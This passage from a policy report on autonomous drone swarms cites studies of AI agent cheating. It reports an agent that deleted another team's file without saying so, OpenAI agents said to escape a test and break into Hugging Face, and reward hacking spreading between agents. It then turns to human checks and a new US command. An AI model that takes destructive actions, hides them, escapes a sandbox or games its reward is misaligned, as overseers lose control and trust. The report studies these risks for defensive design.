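AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks with little supervision, often find similar shortcuts. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

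Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

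None of these agents controlled a weapon, so the rates do not estimate how often a drone group would disobey. The results apply most closely to language-model planners with wide freedom to act, because an auction algorithm cannot delete another team's file and a behaviour tree takes only the actions its engineers gave it. They show that a capable agent can complete a task by crossing a boundary its users cared about, and that the choice of model makes a very large difference. A military that replaced one model with another would therefore need to repeat such tests.

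Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Catching a cheat gave limited protection, as 34 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat also cheated, even though an AI reviewer had rejected it. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the rate was 70 per cent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had seen an empty record.

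Language-model planners aboard separate drones might therefore fail together, even without a shared controller, if they could read one another's plans. Vaid's agents were not flying drones, and drones that exchange only numerical bids have no obvious way to pass on such a trick. Designers who use language models could limit what the planners pass on by letting them share positions and bids but not full plans, and by deleting rejected plans from the shared record.

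### Fuel, weapons and the people who supply them

A faulty controller has much less power than a disloyal general. It cannot persuade other units to join it, and in the systems described so far it depends on people for nearly everything it uses. The eight drones in the launcher hunt run out of weapons after four attacks. The OFFSET robots needed staff to change their batteries. Even the uncrewed ship Defiant would need fuel about once a month.

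These limits control how long a failure lasts better than how much harm it does. A one-way strike drone needs no maintenance after launch, and 100 of them can make 100 attacks on one battery charge each. Reusable drones need a crew to reload them, which gives people a chance to stop, but only if they know something is wrong. If 20 bombers each fly four missions a day and the fault takes 12 hours to find, the crews will have loaded them for 40 faulty missions. Someone checking the results after each flight could limit that to 20 missions. Automated reloading would remove the crews' chance to stop.

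If a central controller on the ground malfunctions, jamming that stops people from recalling the drones may also stop the controller from giving them new tasks. A controller spread across the drones can keep working despite the jamming, which makes it harder to stop if its software goes wrong.

Recall is the most direct limit, but a recall order fails if it has to pass through a controller that is faulty. A safer drone would have a separate receiver connected to the circuit that arms its weapon. The receiver would add weight and cost, and an enemy who obtained its codes could disarm the whole group. These drawbacks seem acceptable for drones that attack near civilians.

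A controller that depends on others for supplies can still have authority, since every general depends on fuel and ammunition too. But this dependence means that the people who load, refuel and repair drones can be an important check on the controller. An armed force that automates those jobs should count the loss of that check as a disadvantage.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States plans to put a human headquarters over this growing force. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026 and that it will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities". Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counts it as the 12th American combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. According to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico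 Speech* (2026), it will be a functional command, meaning it covers a kind of activity instead of a region.

In April, Hegseth told Congress to expect a sub-unified command, which MeriTalk describes as a headquarters inside a larger combatant command. US Southern Command, which covers Central and South America, had just started its own Autonomous Warfare Command to use autonomous platforms, and DefenseScoop could not establish whether Hegseth meant that command. By October, the plan also included a component command in each service, according to Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

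A team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to get the new headquarters working. Its memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, sets a deadline of 7 January for nominating the first commander and calls for talks with Congress by the end of December. A new combatant command needs legislation, but without it, the memo says, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, expects all of Hegseth's latest initiatives to face a long process.

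The new command's approved mission is to bring the armed forces and industry together to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces quickly, but this does not settle who would direct a drone group in battle. US Special Operations Command is a precedent, because it buys its own equipment and trains its forces, while regional commanders normally direct them on operations. If the new command worked the same way, it might choose the controller and its default settings, and a regional commander would launch the drones.

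That arrangement could make human authority much clearer. At present, a commander may not know who set the value assigned to a truck. A single headquarters could name an officer who approves the default settings, record every change, and require local commanders to confirm the settings that affect civilians. Its planned career fields for robotics could also produce officers who understand what the settings do. NSPM-11 requires the annual review of the autonomous weapons directive to ensure that such weapons operate within the chain of command, and reviewers could question the named officer.

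The command could also concentrate too much in one place. Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations", so the people under pressure to field a controller quickly might also judge whether it was ready. If the command bought the same controller for every service, a single error could affect drone groups in several regions on the same day. Buying two independently written controllers would reduce that risk, but it would cost more and make joint missions harder. The command could also let outside officials decide whether to field a controller, as already happens in the senior review of most autonomous weapons.
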